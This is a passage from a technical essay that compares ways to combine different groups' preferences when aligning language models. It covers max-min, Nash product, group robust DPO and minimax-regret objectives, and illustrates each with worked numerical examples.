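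Very consistent choices cause the opposite problem. A 99% choice rate gives a gap of 4.60, a 99.9% rate gives 6.91, and no finite gap is large enough for a response that always wins. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, one group's choices came from a sentiment classifier and always favored the more positive text, while the other group always preferred the shorter text. Such choices never contradict each other, so if a reward model can rank the texts correctly, scaling up all its scores always improves the fit. The size of the scores then depends on when training stops or on a limit the developer imposes. Park and colleagues assume that every person's scores lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. This limit stops the scores from growing indefinitely, but it doesn't give people a common unit, because it doesn't rescale the scores of someone who never gets near it.

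### The lowest raw score

Chakraborty and colleagues' objective, in the notation used here, is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Big[\min_{m}\ v_m(\pi) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

The algorithm finds the lowest-scoring group in each round without shifting or rescaling the reward models' scores. Suppose training on the running example starts from a policy that gives all four responses equal probability. Group 1's average score is 2.25 and group 2's is 0.95, so the first update serves group 2. Adding 4 to each of group 2's scores raises its average to 4.95, so the first update instead serves group 1, which wants the opposite of what group 2 wants.

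Their theory uses a different quantity. To prove that a single pooled reward model fails minorities, they define an alignment gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi) = F_m(\pi^*_m) - F_m(\pi)$$

where $F_m$ is group $m$'s average score minus the penalty and $\pi^*_m$ is the policy that would be best for group $m$ alone. The gap is what a group loses by having to share a model. Any constant in the group's scores appears in both terms and cancels. Their theorem puts a lower bound on this gap that rises with how distinctive the group's preferences are and falls with its share of the data.

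So the argument against pooling is based on shortfalls, while max-min compares levels, and the two can rank responses differently. If we ignore the penalty, D leaves group 1 three points short of its best and group 2 only 0.2 points short. A leaves group 1 no points short and group 2 1.5 points short, while B leaves group 1 short by 1.5 and group 2 by 0.5. Max-min therefore picks the response whose largest shortfall is twice that of either A or B. The proof still holds, because it concerns only pooled training, but a policy can be optimal for the max-min objective and still do badly on the measure that motivated it.

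### One constant for every group

The product rule can't do without a zero, and two versions of the same paper give it different ones. Zhong and colleagues posted the first in March 2024. As Park and colleagues describe it, that version follows Nash's bargaining solution and multiplies each group's gain over its own worst response:

$$\prod_{m} \Big(r_m(x,y) - \min_{y'} r_m(x,y')\Big)$$

Subtracting each group's minimum score cancels any constant added to that group's scores, and changing a group's unit multiplies the product for every response by the same factor, so this formula doesn't require comparing scores between groups. In the running example, each group's worst response already scores 0, so the subtraction changes nothing and the rule picks B. Adding a constant to a group's scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change that choice.

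The formula measures every group's gains from the worst response under consideration, so its result can depend on which bad responses are included. This is a weakness because language models can produce almost any text, including abuse and gibberish. If a fifth response, E, is added to the example with a score of −7 from both groups, the gains become 11.5 and 7 for A, with a product of 80.5, and 10 and 8 for B, with a product of 80. The product rule then switches from B to A, even though neither rule would ever choose E.

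The revised version dates from 2026. It cites journal issues from that year, and the paper's public record still listed only the original in late November 2025. The revision replaces the separate minimums with one shared constant, $C_0$, added to every group's scores. The constant makes the scores positive, as a geometric mean requires, and cancels out when two scores are compared. Zhong and colleagues note that the choice of $C_0$ can still change which policy wins.

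The running example shows how. With $C_0$ added, the product for A is $(4.5 + C_0)\,C_0$ and the product for B is $(3 + C_0)(1 + C_0)$. Multiplied out, these are

$$C_0^2 + 4.5\,C_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_0^2 + 4\,C_0 + 3$$

They are equal at $C_0 = 6$. Below 6 the rule picks B, and above 6 it picks A, as the average rule does. E had the same effect, because a worst score of −7 for both groups amounts to a shared constant of 7. When the policy can mix responses, the change is gradual. The policy always answers B up to $C_0 = 3$, then shifts towards A, reaches an even split at 6, and always answers A from 9 onwards.

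It is no coincidence that the product rule ends up agreeing with the average rule. For a constant much larger than the scores,

$$\log \prod_{m} (C_0 + v_m) = M\log C_0 + \frac{1}{C_0}\sum_m v_m - \frac{1}{2C_0^2}\sum_m v_m^2 + \cdots$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is the sum of the scores, which the average rule maximizes. The product rule favors equality only through the third and later terms, which shrink faster than the second as $C_0$ grows. Equivalently, the product rule measures gains as percentages, and adding a large constant to everyone's score makes a one-point gain nearly the same percentage for everyone.

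An appendix to the revision sets $C_0$ to 8.5. In the running example, that would make the product rule pick A, or answer A about 92% of the time if it can mix answers. Whether 8.5 is large elsewhere depends on how widely the scores vary, because only the ratio of the constant to that variation matters. A developer who reports having maximized Nash welfare with a constant that is large relative to that variation has come close to maximizing the average.

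The shared constant also doesn't fix the original problem, because it shifts every group's zero by the same amount and so preserves any accidental offset between groups. If group 2's reward model happened to score four points higher, it would still score four points higher at every value of $C_0$.

### When an average is also a product

Park and colleagues combine the scores for each response with a formula that also runs from the average to the minimum:

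$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_M) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\alpha r_m}\right)$$

This approaches the average of the scores as $\alpha$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity. Unlike the power means, it works for negative scores. Adding the same constant to every group's scores adds that constant to the result, so the ranking of the options doesn't change. Park and colleagues list this property, translation independence, among their six axioms, and note that Zhong and colleagues' rules satisfy scale independence instead.

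Adding a separate constant $c_m$ to each group $m$'s scores multiplies that group's term in the sum by $e^{\alpha c_m}$, so even an accidental offset weights the groups differently. In the running example, the formula picks B at $\alpha = -1$. Adding 4 to group 2's scores shrinks that group's term to about 1/55 of its size, and the formula then picks A.

The unit matters as well, even when all groups share it. Multiplying every score by a positive number $k$ gives

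$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(k r_1,\dots,k r_M) = k\,\mathrm{Agg}_{k\alpha}(r_1,\dots,r_M)$$

so a change of unit does the same job as a change of $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ fixed at −1, the rule picks B from the original scores, D if both groups' scores double, and A if both shrink to a tenth. Those are the product rule's, the max-min rule's and the average rule's choices from the original table. Since the unit comes from how consistently annotators choose, the same setting of $\alpha$ is closer to max-min with careful annotators and closer to the average with careless ones.

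Exponentials also blur the line between "utilitarian" and "Nash". For any fixed response,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m r_m = \log\left(\prod_m e^{r_m}\right)^{1/M}$$

The average of the scores is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the exponentiated scores, so both rank responses in the same order. And $e^{r}$ is no stranger a candidate for "utility" than $r$. If we write $w = e^{r}$, the Bradley–Terry model says that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$, like a raffle in which each response holds $w$ tickets. For A the two groups' values of $w$ are 90 and 1, with a product of 90. For B they are 20.1 and 2.7, with a product of about 55. The product rule applied to $w$ picks A, just as the average rule does when applied to $r$. Whether a developer has maximized the average or Nash welfare depends on which of the two numbers the developer calls utility. (The equivalence holds for one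 response at a time. For a policy that answers at random, the average of the exponentials differs from the exponential of the average.)

Using $w$ appears to solve the problem of the zero point, but not that of the unit. A value of $w = 0$ means that a response never wins, and adding an arbitrary constant to $r$ multiplies $w$ by an arbitrary factor, which doesn't affect the product rule's result. If a group's errors are three times as large, however, its $w$ is the cube root of what it would otherwise be, which can change the result.

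Park and colleagues reach a similar equivalence from a different kind of data. In their second framework people don't choose between responses. Each person $i$ states a probability $P_i(a)$ for every response $a$, to show how much they like it, and the method pools these opinions into one distribution:

$$P_\alpha(a) \ \propto\ \left(\sum_{i} P_i(a)^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this becomes the geometric mean of the probabilities. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses, relates these probabilities to reward scores by making $P_i(a)$ proportional to $e^{r_i(a)}$. Substituting that into the geometric mean gives a distribution proportional to $e^{\bar r(a)}$, where $\bar r$ is the average score, so multiplying people's probabilities is equivalent to averaging their scores.

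Their theorem extends the match to every $\alpha$, provided all the reward functions share a lower bound. When $\alpha \neq 0$, the algebra seems to need more than a shared lower bound. Both groups in the running example have a lowest score of 0, yet at $\alpha = -1$ pooling their Plackett–Luce probabilities favours B over A by odds of 1.30, while combining their scores gives odds of 2.42. The two calculations agree if the values of $e^{r}$ add up to the same total for every group. Fixing that total sets each group's zero, which then depends on which responses are on the list.

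### What to count from, and in what units

To keep accidents of fitting from deciding who is worst off, a developer has to normalize each group's scores, meaning shift or rescale them, before combining them. The table below shows several ways to do this. The reference policy gives each of the four responses equal probability, so its average scores for the two groups are 2.25 and 0.95. A shortfall is the distance below the score of the group's best response. A share is the position on a scale from the group's worst response, at 0%, to its best, at 100%.

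| What max-min compares | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 4.5, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.3 | D |
| Gain over reference | 2.25, −0.95 | 0.75, 0.05 | −2.25, 0.55 | −0.75, 0.35 | B |
| Shortfall | 0, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 4.5, 0 | 3, 0.2 | A or B |
| Share of range | 100%, 0% | 67%, 67% | 0%, 100% | 33%, 87% | B |

The egalitarian principle in welfare economics concerns levels. Comparing levels makes sense if someone has fixed the zero by other means, for instance by asking annotators which responses are worse than no answer at all. Preference comparisons alone don't fix the zero, so the first row of the table could be replaced by any row obtained by adding constants to it.

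Counting gains over the reference policy is easy because developers already have that policy and can sample from it. Any constant added to a group's reward scores cancels, even one that varies by prompt, provided that both policies answer the same prompts. This method also resembles Nash's original bargaining problem, in which each bargainer's zero is the outcome without a deal. However, it treats the starting point as fair. If the reference policy always answered A, every change would make group 1 worse off, so max-min applied to gains would keep A. Group 2 would be left with its least favourite response and could reasonably object that it never agreed to that starting point.

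The order of operations also matters. Park and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the reference policy's reward only after combining everyone's scores into one, so it gives the combined reward a baseline but doesn't change the zero points of the individual scores.

Shortfalls don't depend on the starting point, and they can naturally be interpreted as how much reward a group loses by sharing a model. To measure them, the developer has to train one extra policy per group to find out what each group could have had. If the policy can mix answers, minimizing the largest shortfall in the example means answering B 60% of the time and A 40%, which leaves both groups 0.9 points short.

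Gains and shortfalls both still depend on the unit, and the unit affects shortfalls in the opposite direction from levels. When group 2's scores triple, the max-min choice by level changes from D to B, which is worse for group 2. The choice by shortfall changes from a tie between A and B to B alone, which is better for group 2 than picking between them at random. A group with a compressed scale seems badly off by level, because its positive scores are low, but hardly harmed by shortfall, because its losses are small. Careless annotators could therefore, by compressing their group's scores, help it when the rule compares levels and hurt it when the rule compares shortfalls. An evenly divided group is the extreme case, since it can halt training when the rule compares levels but always has a shortfall of zero.

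Measuring each group's reward as a share of its attainable range removes the effect of both the zero point and the unit. In the example, B gives each group two-thirds of its range, and no mixture of responses does better for the worse-off group. This approach resembles the alternative to Nash's solution that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, which gives each bargainer the same fraction of the most they could have gained. They objected that under Nash's rule, a bargainer can end up with less after the available options improve in their favour. Their rule measures gains from the outcome without a deal, while the range version measures them from the worst response. If we set the no-deal outcome at zero for both groups, the two rules coincide in this example and select B.

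Normalizing by range can also help against exaggeration. Park and colleagues give an example in which one person rates two responses at 60% and 40%, and everyone else rates them at 20% and 80%. The method takes the lowest probability anyone gave each response and rescales the results to sum to one. Honest reports lead to 33% and 67%. If the first person instead claims 87% and 13%, the result is 60% and 40%, which matches that person's true ratings. This lie stretches the gap between the person's reward scores for the two responses from 0.41 to 1.87. Park and colleagues respond with a payment scheme that charges people for the loss their report causes others. Range normalization would make it pointless to stretch all scores uniformly, although people could still misreport where the middling responses fall.

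The worst response sets the lower end of each group's range, so it can again distort the comparison. Suppose the fifth response scores −2 with group 1 and −20 with group 2. Group 2's range is now 21.5 points wide, and A, its least favourite of the original four, gives it 93%. B gives group 1 only 77%. Max-min by shares therefore switches from B to A because group 2 more strongly dislikes a response that no policy would produce.

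Dividing by the standard deviation is less fragile. The developer samples responses from the reference policy, subtracts each group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a response the policy almost never gives has almost no influence. In the running example the standard deviations are 1.68 and 0.58. B is the only response that puts both groups above their averages, by 0.45 and 0.09 standard deviations, so max-min picks it. The average rule, which picked A before, now picks B too, because equalizing the units removes group 1's advantage from its wider scale. The result now depends on the reference policy, as it did with gains, and if that policy gives nearly the same answer every time, the scores have very little spread to divide by.

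Both ways of removing the unit magnify weak preferences, including ones that don't exist. If an evenly divided group supplies 100 comparisons of two responses, its estimated score gap will typically differ from zero by about 0.2 by chance. Range normalization stretches that 0.2 to the full range from 0% to 100%, so the policy is trained as if a random fluctuation were the group's most important concern. Even when the preference is real, removing the unit assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. A group with a slight taste for shorter answers would count the same as the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. Keeping the fitted unit avoids that assumption but uses the consistency of a group's choices as a measure of their importance, and a developer can't tell from comparisons between two responses which error is smaller.

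## When the quantity evened out is prediction error

Normalization is meant to make reward scores comparable between groups. Group robust DPO, the method of Ramesh and colleagues, instead compares how badly the model predicts each group's choices and shifts training towards the group it predicts worst. (They call it GRPO, a name it shares with the unrelated Group Relative Policy Optimization.) Prediction loss doesn't depend on the zero point of a group's reward scores, and its unit is the same for every group. But a group whose choices the model predicts well doesn't necessarily get good answers.

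### Raising the weight of the worst-predicted group

Each group $m$ has its own set of comparisons, $\mathcal{D}_m$, and its loss is the DPO loss on that set:

$$\mathcal{L}_m(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_m}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x_m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x_m)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x_m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x_m)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the prompt with the group's name added to it. The method looks for the policy whose highest group loss is lowest:

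$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{m}\ \mathcal{L}_m(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_m \alpha_m \mathcal{L}_m(\pi)$$

The weights $\alpha_m$ can't be negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the highest loss. Training uses the right-hand side and adjusts the weights gradually. If group $m$ supplies $n_m$ of the $n$ comparisons, each round goes as follows:

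1. Draw a group at random, with probability $n_m/n$, then draw one of its comparisons and compute the loss $\ell$ on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,n/n_m)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to one.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce $\ell$, with a step proportional to $\alpha_m n/n_m$.

The factor $n/n_m$ corrects for group size. If one group supplies 80% of the comparisons and another 20%, the algorithm draws from the larger group four times as often but counts each draw from the smaller group four times as much. Without the correction, the larger group would gain weight just because it is drawn more often. The weights depend on the sum of past losses, so a group whose loss stays high keeps gaining weight even if the extra training doesn't help it.

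Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, as it is when developers train only a model's last layer, the highest group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Their bound gets worse as the smallest group's share of the data shrinks. They also offer a version that minimizes a mixture of the average loss and the highest group loss, because minimizing only the highest can raise the average.

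Group robust DPO puts the group's name in the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. A flexible enough model could fit every group as if the others didn't exist, which would minimize all the groups' losses at once, including the highest. Ramesh and colleagues similarly prove that when prompts include the group's name, the ordinary optimum also maximizes the lowest penalized group reward. Groups in group robust DPO so compete only for a limited model's capacity to learn, whereas under Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min rule, one answer has to serve every group.

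### Two simulated groups and five countries

Ramesh and colleagues isolated this competition in synthetic experiments with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons. The groups differed in size (80% and 20% of the data), in which responses they compared, or in both. Group robust training had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO in all three cases. It also had a lower worst-group reward error, which is the true reward a group loses when it gets the model's top-ranked response instead of its own favourite. When only size differed, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well.

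In the main version of this experiment, the two groups have the same preferences. Substituting the paper's definitions of the features and weights gives both groups the same true reward for every response to every prompt. The only difference is that the model receives the features in a different order for each group. The groups still compete for the model's four parameters because it uses a single set for both.

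An appendix describes a version in which the groups really disagree and the model has to rank the responses the same way for both. When the groups also compared different responses, the results depended on the loss function. With the DPO loss, the robust method had the lowest worst-group reward error. With a squared loss, called identity preference optimization (IPO), it predicted preferences better for the worst-predicted group than ordinary IPO did, as measured by worst-group loss, but gave worse answers to the worst-served group, as measured by reward error. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the higher reward error to overfitting.

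The experiment on real data used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues used 572 questions from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan, and held out a fifth for validation and testing. Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country, and the model answered with a letter. Compared with ordinary IPO, the robust version lowered the highest group loss, raised the lowest group accuracy (the share of test pairs the model orders correctly) and narrowed the gap in loss between the best and worst groups. The paper presents these results only as graphs averaged over five runs, without exact values.

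Two countries were behind before preference training began, and the algorithm raised their weights. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the base model struggles with these groups. A shortage of data probably wasn't the reason, because if the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, which both had far more questions than China. The test sets were small, though. China's was a tenth of its questions, or about 31, so a single question changes its accuracy by about three points.

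Ramesh and colleagues describe their goal as matching each country's distribution of answers, but their training data don't contain that distribution. Each training pair labels the country's most popular answer as preferred and another answer, picked at random, as rejected. A country split 51 to 49 on a yes-or-no question therefore produces the same data as a unanimous one, and a model that fits the data perfectly always gives the majority's answer. The method protects the worst-predicted country, but it doesn't preserve minority views within each country.

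This labelling also hides a problem with using loss to compare groups. If the same option always wins, every choice is predictable in principle, and any remaining loss comes from model error. Real annotators are less consistent, so some loss can remain even when the model predicts their choices as well as possible.

### The noise floor

Suppose a group picks one response over another with probability $p$. Even a perfect model can't do better than predicting $p$, which gives an average loss of

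$$-\,p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

A group's noise floor is the prediction error that remains even when the model gets the group's choice rates exactly right. Suppose one group picks its more popular response 90% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. The model predicts the second group's rate exactly but estimates the first group's at only 70%.

| | Consistent group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
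| Picks the popular response | 90% | 60% |
| Model's prediction | 70% | 60% |
| Loss | 0.441 | 0.673 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| Avoidable loss | 0.116 | 0 |

The worst-group rule shifts weight toward the divided group, whose loss nothing can reduce. With the step size of 0.5 that Ramesh and colleagues used in their synthetic DPO tests, and with these losses held constant, the divided group's weight relative to the other group's would grow tenfold in about 20 rounds. The consistent group, the only one that further training could help, would soon have almost no influence. Its predictions could even get worse without affecting the objective, because the highest loss would stay at 0.673 until the model's prediction for the consistent group fell to about 51%.

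Changing the loss function doesn't remove the noise floor. With IPO's squared loss, the lowest possible loss is $4p(1-p)$ times the loss of a model that gives both responses the same score. That is 36% for the consistent group and 96% for the divided one. Inconsistent labels compress a group's reward scores and also raise its noise floor, so careless annotators can shift training toward their group without adding anything for the model to learn.

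A model can also predict groups' preferences about equally well but serve some groups much worse than others. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, used the same survey collection but drew each simulated annotator's answer from the country's real distribution, so minorities stayed in the data. For example, 84% of simulated Mexican annotators supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. An ordinary DPO model ordered 75% of test pairs correctly for Mexico and Pakistan, 73% for Indonesia and 68% for Britain. Yet Mexico had by far the largest regret, the reward a group loses by sharing a model, at 3.18. Britain's was 0.78, and the other two countries had none. Each group's regret uses scores from a policy trained for that group, so the units may not match exactly between groups. Still,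 a developer who helped the country with the lowest accuracy would have helped Britain rather than Mexico.

### Subtracting the loss that nobody can avoid

The natural repair is to compare only the avoidable part of each group's loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{m}\ \Big[\mathcal{L}_m(\pi) - \min_{\pi'}\mathcal{L}_m(\pi')\Big]$$

Statisticians call the quantity in brackets excess risk or regret. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use two sources of numbers to show why the subtraction matters. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict both with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0.3 gives average losses of 0.04 and 0.29, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. The worst-loss rule picks 0.6 because 0.26 is less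 than 0.29, although 0.25 of the second source's loss is due to chance. After subtracting the lower of the two losses for each source, the largest regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so minimizing the largest regret picks 0.3.

The lowest achievable loss, which is subtracted from each group's loss, can be defined in two ways. Agarwal and Zhang use the lowest loss that the available models can reach. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) describes the subtraction in terms of each group's Bayes risk, the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. If none of the available models can represent a group's preferences, the extra loss this causes is subtracted under the first definition but remains in the group's regret under the second.

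The running example shows how the repair can favour one group. Suppose the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and compare every pair of the four responses equally often. Group 1 has wide score gaps and a noise floor of 0.311, while group 2 has narrow gaps and a floor of 0.602. In the table, $\beta$ is 1, and group 1's number comes first where there are two.

| Training | Chance of A, B, C, D | Losses | Average reward scores |
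|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.693, 0.693 | 2.25, 0.95 |
| Worst loss, one shared policy | 22%, 30%, 22%, 26% | 0.688, 0.688 | 2.28, 0.97 |
| Worst excess loss, one shared policy | 33%, 31%, 15%, 21% | 0.528, 0.818 | 2.74, 0.81 |
| Group named in the prompt | Group 1: 78%, 17%, 1%, 4%; group 2: 8%, 23%, 38%, 31% | 0.311, 0.602 | 4.08, 1.20 |

When both groups have to share one policy, minimizing the worst loss makes the model predict both groups' choices equally poorly, hardly better than a coin flip. The policy has barely moved from the reference policy, and group 1's reward score is still more than twice group 2's. Minimizing the worst excess loss leaves each group 0.217 above its own floor. But group 1's choices are more predictable, so a poor fit raises its loss further above its floor, and the policy moves towards group 1's favourite response. Group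 2 ends up with a loss worse than a coin flip's and a lower reward score than it had before training. Naming the group in the prompt removes the conflict, because the model can then learn a separate policy for each group and reach both floors.

Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case in which the repair, minimax regret, chooses badly. One model has a loss of 0.5 on the first of two distributions and 0.9 on the second. Another has a loss slightly above 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The worst-loss rule picks the second model, which seems the obvious choice. Minimax regret picks the first because a third model, which does very badly on the second distribution, has a loss of 0 on the first. The second model's largest regret is therefore slightly above 0.5, while the first model's is exactly 0.5. A tiny difference for one group outweighs a large benefit to the other because the first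 group's regret is measured against an unusable model.

Estimating the floors takes a lot of computation. The direct approach trains an extra model on each group's data alone, so five countries would need five more fine-tuned models. The running time of Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm grows linearly with the number of distributions and quadratically with the number of samples. The estimates can also be wrong. A model that memorizes a small group's training choices has a loss near zero, which makes the group look almost perfectly predictable, so developers have to measure the floor on choices the model hasn't seen. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate the floors during training and prove a bound on the resulting errors. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) offers another method that adapts to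 unknown noise levels, and presents it as progress towards handling more groups and larger datasets.

Recent work on preference learning has mostly kept the raw loss. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) protects a DPO model against changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts within a group, and in the choices people make. It limits how far the group weights can move from the training proportions, which would stop a divided group from taking all the weight, but it doesn't subtract a floor. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), on answering questions about European financial regulation, also describes group robust training with the raw worst-group loss. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) considers shifts in the preference data as a whole, motivated by differences between regions and demographic groups. According to the survey *Mathematical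 Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), robust DPO of this general kind concentrates on examples with a high loss. Those can be examples the model hasn't learned yet, but also comparisons on which people are evenly split or annotators made mistakes.

Chidambaram and colleagues measure each group's regret, which is the best reward it could get minus the reward it does get. Their method minimizes the largest regret of any group. It cut Mexico's regret from 3.18 to 1.73 and left the other three countries with none. Because the method compares rewards instead of prediction errors, it avoids the noise floor, but it needs reward scores with a common unit.

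### Why a loss isn't a utility with a minus sign

Welfare functions combine quantities that people want more of, but a loss is something to reduce. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, defines "malfare" as the counterpart of welfare for harms and derives it from nearly the same axioms. The main change is to the Pigou–Dalton principle, which must now favour spreading a harm more evenly. The resulting functions are again power means, but with exponents of 1 or more instead of 1 or less. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same ranges. The average, with exponent 1, belongs to both families. At the extreme exponents, the power mean becomes the lowest utility for welfare and the highest loss for malfare, so group robust DPO is the exact malfare counterpart of max-min.

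The product rule has no such counterpart. Suppose one model has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 for two groups and another has 0.4 for both, so their average losses are equal. Minimizing the product picks the first model, because 0.12 is less than 0.16. The rule therefore favours equality when applied to utilities but inequality when applied to losses. A fair malfare function, such as the root mean square, picks the second model.

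Subtracting losses from a large constant to turn them into utilities doesn't solve this. The loss used in preference learning has no upper limit, so no constant guarantees a positive utility. Cousins also shows that every power mean approaches the average as the constant grows. The shared constant in Zhong and colleagues' product rule has the same effect on reward scores.

A more natural way to get a positive number is to take $e^{-\mathcal{L}_m}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to group $m$'s recorded choices. The product of these over all groups is

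$$\prod_m e^{-\mathcal{L}_m} = e^{-\sum_m \mathcal{L}_m}$$

and maximizing it means minimizing the sum of the losses. Ordinary DPO with equally weighted groups therefore already maximizes "Nash welfare", if utility means being predictable. This matters for papers that apply welfare functions to losses, as *Who Should We Listen to More?* does, because a welfare function's name doesn't reveal which distribution of errors it favours.

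Cousins also finds that malfare is easier to estimate than welfare. Suppose everyone in one group has a utility of 1, while in the other group 1% of members have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. The geometric mean of the two groups' average utilities is 0.1. If we sample 100 people from the second group, there is a 37% chance that all of them have a utility of 0, which would make the estimate 0. The same sample would put the arithmetic mean off by only 0.005. Small samples still cause problems when training with malfare. When Cousins trained classifiers to predict income for five racial groups, giving more weight to badly predicted groups generally improved predictions for those groups on new data, but the classifiers overfit considerably on the smallest groups.

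### How far good predictions go

Fit still matters because any rule applied later can serve a group only as well as the model has learned that group's preferences. In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin flip when the minority was heavily outnumbered. Maximizing the lowest score would not have helped the minority if its scores had come from that model.

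The argument is most convincing when the groups are academic subjects rather than people. Ramesh and colleagues suggest using their method for domains such as mathematics, physics and chemistry, where a high loss is more likely to mean that the model has more to learn. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a similar aim in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. Their method automatically sorts training data into easier and harder groups, penalizes differences in reward between them, and lets the policy move further from the reference policy on the harder data.

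For groups of people, good predictions do lead to good answers under one condition. The algebra in Ramesh and colleagues' proof implies that

$$F_m(\pi^*_m) - F_m(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_m)\,\|\,\pi^*_m(\cdot\mid x_m)\big)\big]$$

where $F_m$ is again the group's average reward minus the penalty and $\pi^*_m$ is the best policy for that group alone. If the policy's implied scores match the group's on every response, the two policies are the same and the shortfall is zero. The condition is that the prompt names the group. A person who doesn't say which country they live in doesn't get the policy that training fitted to their country, and when the groups share one policy, it can't match all of them.

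Even the avoidable part of the loss is a poor guide to which group is badly served, unless the model's predictions are perfect. The model in the earlier example predicts that the consistent group will pick its favourite 70% of the time instead of 90%, an avoidable loss of 0.116. Suppose it also predicts that the divided group will pick its favourite 45% of the time instead of 60%, an avoidable loss of only 0.045. A policy that always gives the response the model ranks higher still gives the consistent group its favourite, but it gives the divided group the wrong response, which lowers that group's reward by 0.41 points. The divided group also has the higher raw loss, 0.718 against 0.441, but its raw loss was higher even when the model predicted its choices perfectly. More comparisons from the divided group could correct the model's ranking, but they couldn't bring the group's loss below 0.673.

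## What equal agreement with annotators means in the experiments

A model can predict a group's choices well and still give the group answers it dislikes, so developers need other ways to check whether a policy serves each group. Papers on group preferences use "alignment" with a group to mean four different measures, and equal scores on one don't imply equal scores on the others.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is the measure closest to prediction error. It is the share of new pairs that a reward model orders the way the group's annotators did. It measures the reward model's fit and doesn't involve a policy. Even if two groups' reward models are both 70% accurate, a developer can combine them with a rule that ignores one group.

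A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a base model's. It reflects the trained model's responses, but only relative to the base model's. A group that dislikes both models' responses can still prefer the trained model's 60% of the time.

Other researchers measure how closely a model matches the distribution of a group's survey answers. They ask the model for the probability of each possible answer to a question, then compare these probabilities with the shares of the group's members who gave each answer, without anyone judging a response. A model that reproduces the group's disagreements gets a perfect score, regardless of which answer a given user would choose.

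Stated agreement ratings come from asking people how much they agree with a text, usually on a scale with labels such as "somewhat agree". Only ratings record whether people like a response at all, rather than whether they prefer it to another. But two people who both choose "agree" may mean different things by it.

### Equal win rates, unequal gains

A win rate counts a narrow preference and a strong one equally. In the running example, the groups' scores share a zero and a unit. Suppose the base model always answers D, and a new policy answers A on half the prompts and C on the other half.

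| Change from D | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To A, on half the prompts | +3 | −1.3 |
| To C, on half the prompts | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Average change | +0.75 | −0.55 |
| Win rate against D | 50% | 50% |

Group 1 prefers the new answer whenever it is A, and group 2 prefers it whenever it is C, so both win rates are 50%. But group 1 has gained and group 2 has lost. A developer who looked only at win rates would conclude that the new policy had made neither group better or worse off.

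If the judges chose at random with the Bradley–Terry odds, the win rates would be 57% and 38%, because people reverse a narrow preference more often than a wide one. So a win rate partly reflects the size of a gain when judges are inconsistent, but not when a judge always applies the group's preference.

### Two simulated tastes and fifty prompts

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues tested their max-min method on two models. The first was GPT-2, which they trained to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the choices favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model led GPT-2 to write positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training made its reviews both positive and short.

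The two tastes don't conflict, however. The majority's choices depended little on length, and the minority's depended little on sentiment, so a short, positive review suits both groups. The experiment tests whether a method overlooks a group. It can't show how the method treats groups when one can gain only if another loses, as happens with every switch in the running example.

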